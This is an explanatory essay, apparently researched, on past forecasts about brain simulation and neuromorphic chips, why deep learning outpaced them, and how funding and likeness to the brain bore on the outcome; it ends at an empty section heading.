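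The gap was still there in 2026. In *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) wrote that spiking networks "remain difficult to train and program", that their software tools were immature and that few commercial tasks made natural use of spikes. They saw more promise in small, low-power devices such as drones and sensors. They added that most neuromorphic chips still run networks trained on GPUs or other conventional hardware.

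## What did experts predict, and who was right?

Henry Markram and Dharmendra Modha quarrelled in public over what counts as a brain simulation, but in 2009 both said a computer might simulate a whole human brain in 2019. Most of the other dates that researchers gave for brain models and the supercomputers to run them have also passed. Many forecasts were too vague to score. Those with a date or a clear standard were much more accurate about the size of machines than about what the machines would be able to do.

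### Markram's ten years

In *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, a talk at the TED Global conference in Oxford in July 2009, Markram described four years of work on a small piece of rodent brain as a proof of concept and said his group was now scaling up to the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and if it worked he would send TED a hologram to talk to them. *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, by Fildes, reported the same promise for BBC News. TED published the talk under the title *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009), with a profile that said Markram would "soon" simulate a whole rat brain in real time.

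Markram may have been joking about the hologram, but it was the closest thing to a test in his forecast, which gave no other way to tell whether he had built a brain.

Markram presented computing power as the main obstacle. He said a handful of equations was enough to simulate the activity of the cortex, but "what you do need is a very big computer". He estimated that each neuron required one laptop, or 10,000 laptops for the column of cortex that his group was running on Blue Gene. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, 8.6 million times as many as the column. Supercomputers were then getting roughly 1,000 times faster every decade, and at that rate they would take about 23 years to become 8.6 million times faster. On Markram's figures, a computer that could simulate a human brain would arrive around 2032, unless his programmers found a way to simulate a neuron with much less computing power.

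In 2020, Mackenzie asked Markram in *The Markram Interviews Part Three* whether he had failed. Markram said his group had not completed a digital brain but had passed most of the key milestones. He said he had expected neuroscientists to put their data into open databases on a large scale, but they had been slower to do so than he hoped. He also said that the grants had set out specific scientific tasks, whereas his public remarks were "vision statements", and that he wished he had done more to counter media hype.

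The point about data is sound, and it matches what critics such as Sebastian Seung had said about the missing wiring diagrams. But in 2009 Markram had told his audience that he had the equations and needed a bigger computer, so he had misjudged which problem was hard. Blaming the media is less convincing, since reporters only repeated the date he gave on stage. Markram also argued that a timeline forces scientists to work out what a goal requires. That may be a good reason to set one, but his listeners couldn't have known that "10 years" was meant to motivate scientists rather than to estimate when the work would be done.

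By 2020, Henry Markram had scaled back his predictions. He expected a first draft of a whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028, and said the human brain was not yet on Blue Brain's roadmap. His group had worked out where to place 88 billion synapses among the roughly 11 million neurons of the mouse neocortex, but the human brain has about 8,000 times as many neurons.

### Modha's extrapolation

Modha got his date by extending a trend, and he published the working. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, reported that IBM's latest simulation was about 4.5% of the scale of the human cortex. It ran at 1/83 of real time on a machine with 144 terabytes (TB) of memory and a speed of 0.5 petaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. A full-sized model would need 22 times as much memory, and running it in real time would also take 83 times the speed:

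$$\frac{144\ \text{TB}}{0.045} = 3{,}200\ \text{TB} \qquad\qquad \frac{0.5\ \text{petaflops} \times 83}{0.045} \approx 920\ \text{petaflops}$$

Modha himself estimated that a near real-time simulation at human scale would need 4,000 terabytes of memory and a little over 1,000 petaflops (1 exaflop). He plotted the speeds of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since the early 1990s, extended the trend lines by ten years and concluded that such a simulation "may become possible" in 2019.

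The figure of 83 was a favourable starting point. On the same page, Modha described the cat-scale simulation as 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. The same calculation starting from 1,000 gives 11 exaflops.

Others made similar forecasts. *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (Fischetti, 2011) reported that IBM expected to need 880,000 processors to match the human cortex and hoped to have them by 2019. The 2009 simulation had used 147,456 processors for 4.5%, so IBM was also counting on each processor doing several times as much. In 2012 Hans Werner Meuer, who co-founded the Top500 list of supercomputers, told a meeting at the House of Lords that exaflop machines would exist by 2019. Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade* reported this as a forecast of computers powerful enough to simulate the human brain. He also relied on performance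 doubling every 18 months.

Horst Simon, who had co-written IBM's cat-scale paper, came to reject extrapolating supercomputer performance. In an interview about 20 years of the Top500 list with NERSC, an American supercomputing centre, he called it "wrong" to extend the list's straight-line trend for another decade, because it was not clear what kind of machine would reach an exaflop.

Simon was right, though the line was only three years off, which is fairly good for a ten-year forecast. In February 2020, Getov was still asking the question in *Are Supercomputers Going to Reach the Exaflop per Second Barrier Soon?* Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first machine on the list to pass an exaflop in 2022. ScienceBlog's *Supercomputing* gives its score in May 2023 as 1.194 exaflops.

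The exaflop computer arrived, but the predicted whole-brain simulation did not come with it. In 2013 Japanese and German scientists used almost 83,000 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate one second of 1% of a brain's activity, according to TOP500's *An 83,000-Processor Supercomputer Can Only Match 1% of Your Brain*. The simulation took 40 minutes, 2,400 times slower than real time. If the work grows in proportion to the size of the network, simulating a whole brain in real time would have needed 240,000 K computers, or about 2,500 exaflops. The comparison is rough because the scientists used different software from IBM's, but it shows how much Modha's estimate of one exaflop depended on the efficiency of his own program.

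Faster machines alone did not help much. According to R&D World's *Researchers Find Algorithm for Large-Scale Brain Simulations* (2018), existing simulation software could represent about 1% of the brain's neurons on a petascale supercomputer, and would represent only slightly more on machines 10 to 100 times faster. Programmers had to redesign the software before they could use the new hardware.

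IBM had reached human scale early by giving up speed. Modha wrote in 2014 that his team had run a human-scale simulation 1,500 times slower than real time, and added that "we have not built the brain, or any brain". The Chinese Digital Brain of 2024 had as many neurons as a human brain but far fewer synapses. In January 2026, Future Timeline's *Human brain-scale simulations move a step closer* (2026) reported a method that made setting up large networks on GPUs more than ten times faster, but still described human-scale simulations as something for future supercomputers.

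Modha's forecast was therefore right about size but wrong about speed. He made no forecast about intelligence. In 2009 he wrote that his rat-scale simulation did not behave like a rat, and that neuroscience could not yet explain how to wire up a cognitive system.

Modha and Markram's agreement on 2019 also meant less than it seemed to, because they had different simulations in mind. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University estimated that whole brain emulation would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, Modha's exaflop, if simple spiking neurons were enough. It would take about 10²² if it required the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, which Markram was modelling. Someone who believed Modha's extrapolation therefore had reason to think Markram's date was much too early.

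### Sejnowski and Horgan, 2010

Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, discussed both projects in his Scientific American article *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. The subheading was "Sooner than you think". His reasons were that neuroscientists were beginning to map the brain's wiring and record from many neurons at once, and that computers kept getting faster. He wrote that some people expected the first results of reverse-engineering the brain within the decade, and that this was "becoming increasingly plausible".

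The article was more careful than its subheading. Sejnowski pointed out that neither simulation had senses or muscles, and that the activity in both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than a cat's behaviour. He wrote that even a real-time simulation of the basic elements of a human brain in 2019 would at best resemble "a baby brain, or perhaps a psychotic one". He was more hopeful about devices that borrow principles from the brain, such as radios that share the airwaves efficiently, power grids that manage themselves and cars that drive better than people. He gave no dates for the cars or the grids beyond "soon". Self-driving cars did arrive, but their makers built them with deep learning, before anyone had worked out the brain's circuits.

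He also said that GPUs now gave a desktop computer the speed of a supercomputer from ten years earlier, and he took this as another sign that brain simulation was coming. Cireşan and colleagues published their GPU results on handwritten digits the same year.

The science writer John Horgan replied in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that neither Modha nor Markram could reproduce even the simplest operation of a healthy, waking brain. He compared their simulations to the aeroplanes that some Melanesian islanders built from palm fronds after the Second World War, which had the right parts but could not fly. Neuroscientists did not know what a simulation should include or how neurons encode information, and the code might keep changing with experience. Estimates of the brain's computing power usually count one operation per spike per synapse, which could be far too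 low if the brain also processes information at other levels. AI pioneers such as Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon had made similar predictions for decades and been wrong.

Horgan was right about brain simulation, and largely for the right reasons, since a lack of knowledge held the field back more than a lack of computing power. He was less reliable on AI in general. Because nobody understood neural codes, he dismissed claims that computers would soon match or surpass people, yet deep networks later matched or surpassed them at many intellectual tasks while the codes remained unsolved. Like Sejnowski and Markram, he assumed that building an intelligent machine required understanding the brain.

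### The argument over TrueNorth, 2014 and 2015

When IBM announced TrueNorth in August 2014, Yann LeCun wrote to journalists to criticise it. LeCun had developed convolutional networks at Bell Labs and was then head of AI research at Facebook. Markoff (2014) quotes him in the New York Times report *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* as saying that the chip seemed "very limited in many ways". He thought IBM had not properly tested its ability to detect pedestrians and cars, and said the task "won't impress anyone in computer vision or machine learning" anyway. He doubted that IBM's approach would ever outpace the fastest commercial processors, but thought special-purpose chips for neural networks might well be useful.

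Sejnowski disagreed. He told Markoff that TrueNorth was "like the first transistor" and would need many generations before it could compete. After that, he said, the design could go into mobile phones, which "Yann's G.P.U.s will never be able to do".

LeCun has the better record so far. Google's TPU and IBM's later NorthPole are special-purpose chips for ordinary deep networks. Phones now contain circuits for neural networks, but these perform the multiplications used in deep learning and don't send spikes. Sejnowski could reply that "many generations" have not passed. He gave no date, so nobody can prove him wrong, and LeCun's "ever" has the same weakness. LeCun also gave little weight to energy use, where TrueNorth did well.

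*TrueNorth*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, made a much bolder forecast. It predicted that a normal computer in the real world would fail at understanding speech in a noisy office, recognising a person in sunglasses, or reading a text well enough to answer questions about it, while brain-like computers would do all of these things and more. Deep networks on GPUs now do all three, and the successors to the TrueNorth chip do not do them any better. The article was contrasting two kinds of computer, and deep networks succeeded on the kind it expected to fail, so calling the networks brain-like does little to rescue the forecast.

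IBM's long-term aspiration, according to Modha (2014) in *Archives for November 2014*, was a "1%-human-scale" system of 4,096 TrueNorth chips, with a trillion synapses, running on 4 kilowatts. The 1% refers to synapses. The system would have had closer to 5% of a human brain's neurons, because TrueNorth has so few synapses per neuron. The machine IBM announced for the US Air Force in 2017 had 64 chips, one sixty-fourth of that 4,096, and IBM then moved on to NorthPole.

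LeCun made his objection more general the following year. At a talk at MIT, he was asked about spiking chips and about hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), a theory of the cortex promoted by the company Numenta. He replied that neither had done well on the field's standard datasets or beaten any existing benchmark, according to *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry*, a blog post by someone who heard him speak. He had said much the same of HTM in an online question session, reproduced in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*. There he added that its inventors had "greatly underestimated" how hard it is to turn such concepts into a working method, and asked whether their algorithm was minimising anything.

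The blogger thought this was unfair coming from LeCun, who had worked on convolutional networks for two decades while they beat no benchmarks and people told him he was wasting his time. The objection is serious because someone applying LeCun's test in 2005 might have given up on the approach that won seven years later. But the blogger overstated the similarity between the two cases. According to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), LeCun's networks could already read handwriting well enough to be useful by 1995. Spiking networks had no comparable success in 2015. The best results on TrueNorth came a year later, from networks that IBM had trained with backpropagation.

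LeCun (2016), in *Leçon Inaugurale au Collège de France*, recommended taking inspiration from the brain without copying it. In interview extracts in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said he disliked hearing that deep learning "works just like the brain" because such claims created hype, which had led to earlier collapses in AI.

### What AI researchers told pollsters

Surveys give a better idea of what the field expected than famous individual forecasts, which are famous partly because they are bold. In 2006, at AI@50, a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers put multiple-choice questions to an audience that included many prominent researchers as well as graduate students. The organisers did not publish the answers, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes a selection.

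In 2006, 110 audience members answered a question about when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of these, 11% said within ten years and 14% said in 11 to 25 years. Another 40% said more than 50 years and 14% said never, so most of the audience did not expect knowledge of the brain to produce thinking machines soon. On a similar question about the brain's basic operations, 18% thought that researchers already understood enough or would within ten years. The minority who expected enough understanding within ten years were wrong.

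They were just as doubtful about machines in general. When asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 100 out of 123 chose "more than 50 years" or "never". Nobody can judge the "more than 50 years" answer until 2056, but it looks much less likely to be right now than it did then.

Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey between November 2012 and May 2013, starting a few weeks after AlexNet's victory. They asked four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They received 170 responses from 549 people. The first question was which approaches "might contribute the most" to machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents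 could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17 options, which included these:

| Approach | Share of respondents choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Some method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
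| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| No method at all | 17.8% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

The percentages for all 17 options add up to 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. A tick was therefore a weak endorsement, and the survey can't show which approach respondents would have chosen if limited to one. Müller and Bostrom called the list an eclectic mix and attached little importance to the particular options.

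Even so, the ranking was a poor guide to what followed. Deep learning combined neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which each got between 35% and 40%. All three ranked below cognitive science and cognitive architectures, which are designs that join separate modules for functions such as memory and planning. Those two fields have contributed far less to the systems that now lead AI. The respondents did rate neural networks well above logic, the basis of much early AI.

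Opinion on whole brain emulation split sharply. In the AGI group 46% chose it, while none of the most-cited authors did. Only 29 of those 100 authors had replied, which limits what the zero can show. Suppose a tenth of all highly cited authors favoured emulation. The chance of finding none in a random sample of 29 would be

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

or just under 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the result rules out support of more than about 10%. The zero is more telling because each person could choose several options at no cost. It also leaves no doubt that the two groups of respondents differed, since at the AGI group's rate of 46% the chance of getting no ticks from 29 people would be about one in 60 million.

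But the calculation assumes that the 29 were a random sample, when they had chosen whether to respond. The other 71 might have included many supporters of emulation. Müller and Bostrom personally emailed 17 of them to urge them to respond, and two did. The response rate among AGI participants was much higher, at 65%, perhaps because they knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted the conferences.

The most-cited authors were right to ignore emulation, which has contributed nothing important to today's AI. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between the groups, so they had no evidence that the leading authors rated neural networks more highly than anyone else did. Experts can recognise an unpromising approach without knowing which of the others will succeed. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave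 for human-level machines.

### Who expected deep learning to win?

Some people backed neural networks long before 2012, and LeCun is the best-known example. According to MIT Technology Review, he spent almost a decade before 1995 working on what many computer scientists considered a bad idea. The article calls his first success a "false dawn", and Communications of the ACM's *The Network Effect* says deep learning then spent time in the "intellectual wilderness".

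Two of LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs made written bets about the future of neural networks. Vladimir Vapnik preferred kernel machines, a rival method with a stronger mathematical theory, and KDnuggets' *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (2014) still covered his argument with LeCun over the two approaches. In March 1995 Vapnik bet Larry Jackel, the head of their department, a dinner that within ten years nobody in their right mind would be using neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel bet another dinner that within five years people would understand why large networks worked so well. Both men lost their own bets, because people kept using the networks without understanding why they worked.

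Vapnik's forecast is one of the clearest on record because it had a date, a standard for judging it and a stake. It also shows how hard the timing was to predict. The forecast had proved wrong by 2005, but a researcher who chose kernel machines in 1995 would still have had a very successful decade. Researchers who chose neural networks that year had to wait 17 years for them to dominate.

The best predictions came just before the breakthrough, from people who already had results. Cireşan and colleagues argued in 2010 that progress in hardware might matter more than new algorithms. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in the 2012 AlexNet paper that their results should improve simply with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. They gave no date or figure, but they named a testable cause and were right about it. Neither group predicted that deep learning would dominate most of AI, including language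 and speech.

### The scores

| Date | Forecaster and claim | Testable? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Vapnik: nobody sensible will use 1995-style neural networks by 2005 | Yes | Wrong |
| 2009 | Markram: a human brain within 10 years | Date clear, standard vague | Wrong |
| 2009 | Modha: by 2019, an exaflop computer | Yes | Three years late |
| 2009 | Modha: by 2019, a near real-time simulation at human scale "may become possible" | Partly, because of "may" | Not achieved by 2019; size reached only at low speed or with few synapses |
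| 2010 | Sejnowski: devices based on brain principles, soon | No | Similar devices arrived through deep learning |
| 2010 | Horgan: no reason to expect artificial brains soon | Loosely | Right about brain simulation |
| 2012 | Meuer, in Computer Weekly: exaflop computers by 2019 | Yes | Three years late |
| 2012 | Krizhevsky and colleagues: faster GPUs and more data will improve results | Direction only | Right |
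| 2014 | LeCun, in Markoff: TrueNorth's approach is unlikely to outpace the fastest commercial chips | No end date | Right so far |
| 2014 | Sejnowski, in Markoff: after many generations, such chips will compete and suit phones | No date | Has not happened |
| 2014 | The Conversation: normal computers will fail at real-world speech, faces and text | Yes | Wrong |
| 2014 | Modha: a 4,096-chip system as a long-term aspiration | Size clear, no date | IBM changed course after a 64-chip system |
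| 2020 | Markram: a first draft of a mouse brain by 2024–2028 | Date clear, "draft" vague | Open until 2028 |

None of these people gave a probability, so their forecasts are hard to score fairly. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Markram's prediction failed, so his score would be 0.9², or 0.81, if he meant 90%, which is very bad, but only 0.09 if he meant 30%, which is good. Modha's "may become possible" could mean almost any probability.

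The forecasts of computer speed did best because Modha and Meuer could draw on nearly 20 years of speed measurements. Their error was to assume that the rate of growth would not slow down. Forecasters had no such record for ability. The simulations performed no tasks, so nobody had measured how a simulated brain's skill improved with its size. Forecasters had to guess whether an exaflop computer would produce a working mind, and Markram and the writers who followed him mostly guessed that it would.

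The sceptics were more accurate, but anyone who doubted every ambitious technology would have a similar record, because most miss their first deadline. LeCun's scepticism was more useful than Horgan's because he gave a reason to doubt brain-like systems in particular. In 2014 they had no competitive results on shared tests, while deep networks had many. Horgan's doubts about artificial brains gave readers in 2010 no reason to expect that another kind of neural network would soon succeed.

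## How much did funding matter?

Brain-inspired computing had far more grant money than deep learning in the years before 2012, so grants can't explain why a deep network won the ImageNet contest that year. Afterwards, companies began spending sums on deep learning that no research programme could match, which helps explain how large its lead became.

In the table below, the Human Brain Project's figures come from Scientific American. The SyNAPSE total is the sum of four years of figures in DARPA's budget documents, and IBM's share comes from eWeek. The SpiNNaker figures come from REF 2021, Britain's assessment of university research, and The Engineer's *Brain power*. The figure for CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, comes from *AI in Canada*, a page on a personal website, so it is only a rough guide. The figure for Google comes from *How Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton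 revolutionized artificial intelligence* (Siegel, 2015).

| Project | Period | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | European Union | €406 million |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | Partners | €201 million |
| SyNAPSE, all teams | October 2009 to September 2013 | DARPA | $77 million |
| SyNAPSE, IBM's team only | 2008–2013 | DARPA | $53 million |
| SpiNNaker | From about 2005 | EPSRC, a British research council | More than £3.3 million, or more than £5 million |
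| CIFAR's neural network programme | From 2004 | CIFAR | About C$1 million a year |
| Neural network research at Google | By April 2015 | Google | $400 million |

### What the money bought

The Human Brain Project had a funding target of €1 billion, but its total funding was €607 million, including partners' contributions, according to EBRAINS's *Human Brain Project*. When the European Union announced the award in 2013, IRB Barcelona, one of the 124 research organisations taking part, reported that Europe would invest €500 million over ten years. If partners were supposed to contribute the other €500 million, the EU paid about 81% of its share and the partners only about 40% of theirs.

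Most of this €607 million paid for neuroscience and only part for computing, so it shouldn't be treated as a failed bet on brain-like AI. About 500 scientists worked on the project, which left roughly €120,000 per scientist per year to cover all costs, including salaries and equipment. EPSRC and the University of Manchester paid to design and build SpiNNaker, according to the university's *Human Brain Project (HBP) Home Page*, while the Human Brain Project paid for support, software and online access.

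SyNAPSE is a better comparison because it aimed to build intelligent machines. DARPA budgeted $17.0 million for it in the 2010 financial year, $23.7 million in 2011 and $29.6 million in 2012, and the 2013 figure was $6.8 million. These figures add up to $77.1 million but leave out the programme's first year. Press reports give a total of more than $100 million, which would require at least another $23 million from that year or from other parts of DARPA's budget. Either total is ordinary for the agency. Asimov Press' *DARPA Neurotechnology* counts at least 40 DARPA programmes related to neurotechnology in 24 years, many with budgets between $50 million and $100 million.

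The two figures for SpiNNaker may differ because The Engineer's figure covers a project shared by four universities. By either figure, the machine cost very little for a computer with a million processors.

Deep learning's grants were smaller still. At the exchange rates of the time, the Human Brain Project received more than 80 times as much per year as CIFAR's programme. But CIFAR's C$1 million a year is well below the true cost of deep learning research, because university salaries and other grants also supported the work, and DARPA started its own deep learning programme in 2009. The equipment was cheap. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards that sold for about $500 each when new.

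### What video games paid for

A $500 card was cheap because millions of other people bought the same one. If a new chip costs $500 million to design and the maker sells 10 million cards, each buyer contributes $50 towards the design. If only 1,000 laboratories buy one, each has to contribute $500,000.

Nvidia spent about $1 billion on research and development in the year to January 2012, roughly 13 times what DARPA spent on SyNAPSE in four years. Most of that money came from selling graphics chips. Nvidia also paid to develop its CUDA programming language and built the circuits CUDA needed into ordinary gaming cards, so people who bought a card to play games helped pay for a research tool that most of them never used.

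IBM had to create the equivalent for its chips from scratch, partly with DARPA's money. eWeek reported that by August 2013 IBM's researchers had written a simulator, a programming language, a teaching curriculum and a library of more than 150 "corelets", reusable blocks that each describe a network of neurons for one function. Modha compared the effort to creating "a FORTRAN for synaptic computing chips", referring to the language IBM released in the 1950s. These tools were useful only to people with access to an experimental IBM chip.

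Counting Nvidia's spending reverses the comparison. More money went into the hardware that deep learning used than into all neuromorphic chips combined, although deep learning researchers never had to raise it. Someone comparing AI research budgets in 2010 would have missed this money because almost nobody was spending it on AI.

### Which came first, money or results?

The Human Brain Project won its award based on a plan. DARPA also signed its first SyNAPSE contracts before IBM had built a chip or simulated a network the size of a cat's cortex. DARPA's spending on the program rose every year until 2012, while the results were still small prototypes.

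DARPA then stopped funding SyNAPSE before the program's best result appeared. It had requested $24.0 million for the program for 2013. In March 2014, five months before IBM announced TrueNorth, DARPA described SyNAPSE in the past tense and listed no further money for it in that part of the budget, including for the planned robot with 100 million neurons. DARPA may have stopped for reasons other than the technology, since the whole electronics budget lost $30 million in 2013, largely through cuts by Congress.

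Deep learning attracted large sums after it had produced results. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, and the following year Siegel wrote of a "$400-million boost" to neural network research. By then deep networks had won public contests whose results any investor could check. Later investors could also look at the scaling curves of 2020.

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone planned to spend roughly $500 billion that year on data centres and other long-lived assets, much of it for AI. That is about 750 times what the Human Brain Project received in ten years. Spending at this scale directly strengthens deep learning's position because it pays for larger models, and for chips and software designed around them, which any rival approach would have to match.

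Some private investors still fund neuromorphic companies, even though the field has had no win comparable to AlexNet's. In December 2025 the start-up Unconventional AI raised $475 million to design computers that approach the brain's energy efficiency, before it had a product to sell. That first round was about six times what DARPA spent on SyNAPSE over four years. Innatera, a Dutch company that makes spiking chips for sensors, raised $21 million in 2024.

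CIFAR's programme is the most important exception on the deep learning side. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed it in 2004, when neural networks were out of favour, according to CIFAR (2024). Hinton had also made bold claims about the brain, predicting that research on learning in artificial networks would converge on the methods evolution had found, and that much data about the brain would "suddenly make sense". CIFAR was also funding a vision, but it risked far less money.

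### What the funders rewarded

The European Union set up a competition in which projects could ask for up to a billion euros. Frégnac blamed the size of the prize for the overpromising that followed. He described an "economy of promises", in which people justify a project by its promised results as if they were guaranteed. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the Human Brain Project, told Scientific American that the project might not have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it".

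Such a contest can favor overestimates even if every applicant is honest. Suppose several teams estimate what they can achieve in ten years, and some guess too high and others too low. If the judges prefer the boldest plan, the winner will probably be a team that guessed too high. A forecaster should therefore expect the winner of a large competition to fall short of its plan.

SyNAPSE had a different problem, which was that DARPA stated many of its milestones as numbers of neurons. DARPA's list of achievements for 2011 included a simulation of about a million neurons and tools for designing systems of 100 billion. In 2014 it reported that million-neuron chips had performed behavioural tests in a virtual environment, and that researchers had compared a chip with the best existing methods on a perception task, but it gave no scores. It had developed standard tests for large neuromorphic systems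 by 2010, so it could probably have set a performance target too. A contractor whose next contract depends on reaching a million neurons has good reason to give up other things to reach it. TrueNorth reached that number with a fortieth of the planned synapses and no learning.

Ten-year plans are also hard to change. Frégnac pointed out that neuromorphic chips might be out of date by the end of the Human Brain Project, because testing a new kind of computer takes years and conventional chips keep improving in the meantime. He also argued that funders can invest so much in a project that they can no longer withdraw, and it is then "doomed to succeed" whatever it produces. He wrote that some of the European officials overseeing the Human Brain Project agreed.

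The Human Brain Project could change its managers and move money between laboratories, which competed for grants in each of its four phases, but it had more difficulty giving up its original goal. After the 2014 dispute and the later change of leadership, the University of Manchester's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million from the European Commission* still promised a first simulation of the human brain by 2023, though not one that copied every detail.

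CIFAR's researchers could change their methods more easily as results came in because they had no machine to finish and their programme came up for renewal periodically. It was renewed in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*. In 2006 Hinton was promoting networks that learned one layer at a time from unlabelled data. Six years later his group won the ImageNet contest by training a whole network on labelled photographs. A ten-year plan written in 2006 might have committed the researchers to the earlier method.

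### The case for backing long shots

Public funders can reply that backing long shots is their job. A company has little reason to pay for research that may take 20 years and that competitors can copy, so if governments also wait for benchmark wins, some good ideas will never be developed enough to achieve them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018) reports that many people regard DARPA as a model for innovation because it takes risks and tolerates failure. By that standard, SyNAPSE was a reasonable use of a small part of DARPA's budget, even though it didn't produce the intended machines.

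Deep learning is good evidence for this view. Hinton told CIFAR that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship, which let him do research alongside his teaching. AlexNet came 25 years later, long after a funder that demanded a competitive product within ten years would have stopped paying.

People remember CIFAR's programme because it succeeded. Few people write histories of small programmes that supported an unpopular idea for 20 years and got nothing, so we can't infer from one success how often patient funding succeeds. CIFAR's programme does show that patient funding can be cheap. The Human Brain Project's budget would have paid for more than 80 such programmes for ten years, and a funder that can't tell which idea will work has a good reason to spread its money across several.

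Some research can't be done that cheaply. A brain atlas or a new chip needs expensive equipment and many people working to a common standard. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, defended large data-gathering projects to Scientific American, saying that big science is "not always about moonshots". O'Leary wanted Europe to support both small, focused research and ambitious joint projects.

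### What a forecaster can infer from a budget

A large grant is evidence about an approach only if the funder can tell good approaches from bad ones. Suppose a forecaster gives an approach a 10% chance of success. Suppose also that funders give large grants to 80% of the approaches that will succeed and to 60% of those that will fail. After the approach wins a large grant, its chance of success is

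$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.13$$

The percentages are invented, but they show why the grant should change the forecast only slightly. The size of the grant matters less than what the funder knew when awarding it. If funders mainly reward bold promises, the two rates may be equal, and the grant is then no evidence about the approach.

Counting both a benchmark win and the investment that follows it as evidence of an approach's quality would count the same information twice, because investors are reacting to a result the forecaster can also see. But a larger budget is still a good reason to expect better systems when an approach improves predictably with more computing power, as deep learning did. Blue Brain had no such relationship between the size of a simulation and its usefulness, so a forecaster in 2013 had no basis for estimating how much progress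 a billion euros would produce.

Announced budgets are also unreliable. The Human Brain Project received 61% of its headline figure, and SyNAPSE got 29% of what DARPA had requested for 2013. A forecaster who uses budgets at all should check how much the funder paid and for what. It also helps to check who else is paying to improve the tools an approach depends on. People who played video games paid for improvements to the GPUs that deep learning used.

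## Is likeness to the brain a sign that an approach will work?

A forecaster who can learn little from a project's budget can look at its design instead. The builders of brain-like machines thought their designs gave them an advantage because they were copying the brain, which already worked.

### The case for copying

In 2005 nobody knew whether any existing AI method could lead to general intelligence, but the human brain was known to produce it, using about 20 watts. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) compared the brain with Roadrunner, the supercomputer that then came closest to matching a person's ability to drive in rush-hour traffic. Roadrunner weighed 227 tonnes and used about 3 megawatts, 150,000 times as much power as a brain.

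An engineer who copies the brain knows that a solution exists, while one who invents a new design may be looking for something that doesn't. An exact enough copy of the brain should work even if nobody understands why. Brains also seem to improve with size. The neuroscientist Richard Granger told IEEE Spectrum that mammals with big brains can do far more than those with small ones, without severely diminishing returns. Someone who copied a small piece of brain could therefore hope to gain a lot by making the copy bigger.

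This is a good argument for a complete copy, but all the programmes from SyNAPSE to the Human Brain Project built partial ones. A partial copy works only if it includes the features that matter, and we can't tell from the brain's existence which those are. For example, TrueNorth and Blue Brain's 2015 model both left out learning, which is essential to intelligence.

A partial copy can also reproduce the brain's drawbacks without its abilities. Yudkowsky (2021) points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row when it recognises something. It makes up for this by doing an enormous amount in parallel. Transistors switch billions of times a second, so an engineer who copies the brain's extreme parallelism may be solving a problem that chips don't have. That parallelism can also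 be hard to build, as HRL's trouble with wiring shows.

### Ader's bat-winged aircraft

Yann LeCun illustrated his warning against copying the brain with an example from aviation in *L'apprentissage Profond*, the slides for his 2016 lecture at the Collège de France. In the 1890s the French engineer Clément Ader built steam-powered aircraft with wings modelled on a bat's. His *Éole* left the ground in 1890, 13 years before the Wright brothers flew, but he never achieved sustained, controlled flight.

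Birds and bats had proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not which of their features made it possible. Engineers learned from aerodynamics that aircraft didn't need feathers or flapping wings. LeCun asked which details of the brain are likewise only products of evolution and biochemistry, and what the equivalent of aerodynamics would be for intelligence. He thought that blindly copying the brain without such principles was "doomed to failure".

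The comparison explains well what went wrong with brain-like machines, but it wrongly suggests that engineers need a theory first. Deep learning succeeded without one, and its builders instead had a way to test their ideas. So did the Wright brothers, who in 1901 measured the lift of about 200 small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel. They also took the idea of steering by twisting the wings from birds, and tried it on a kite before flying with it themselves. Deep learning researchers could test their ideas on ImageNet, while Blue Brain had no equivalent test.

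### Markram against Modha

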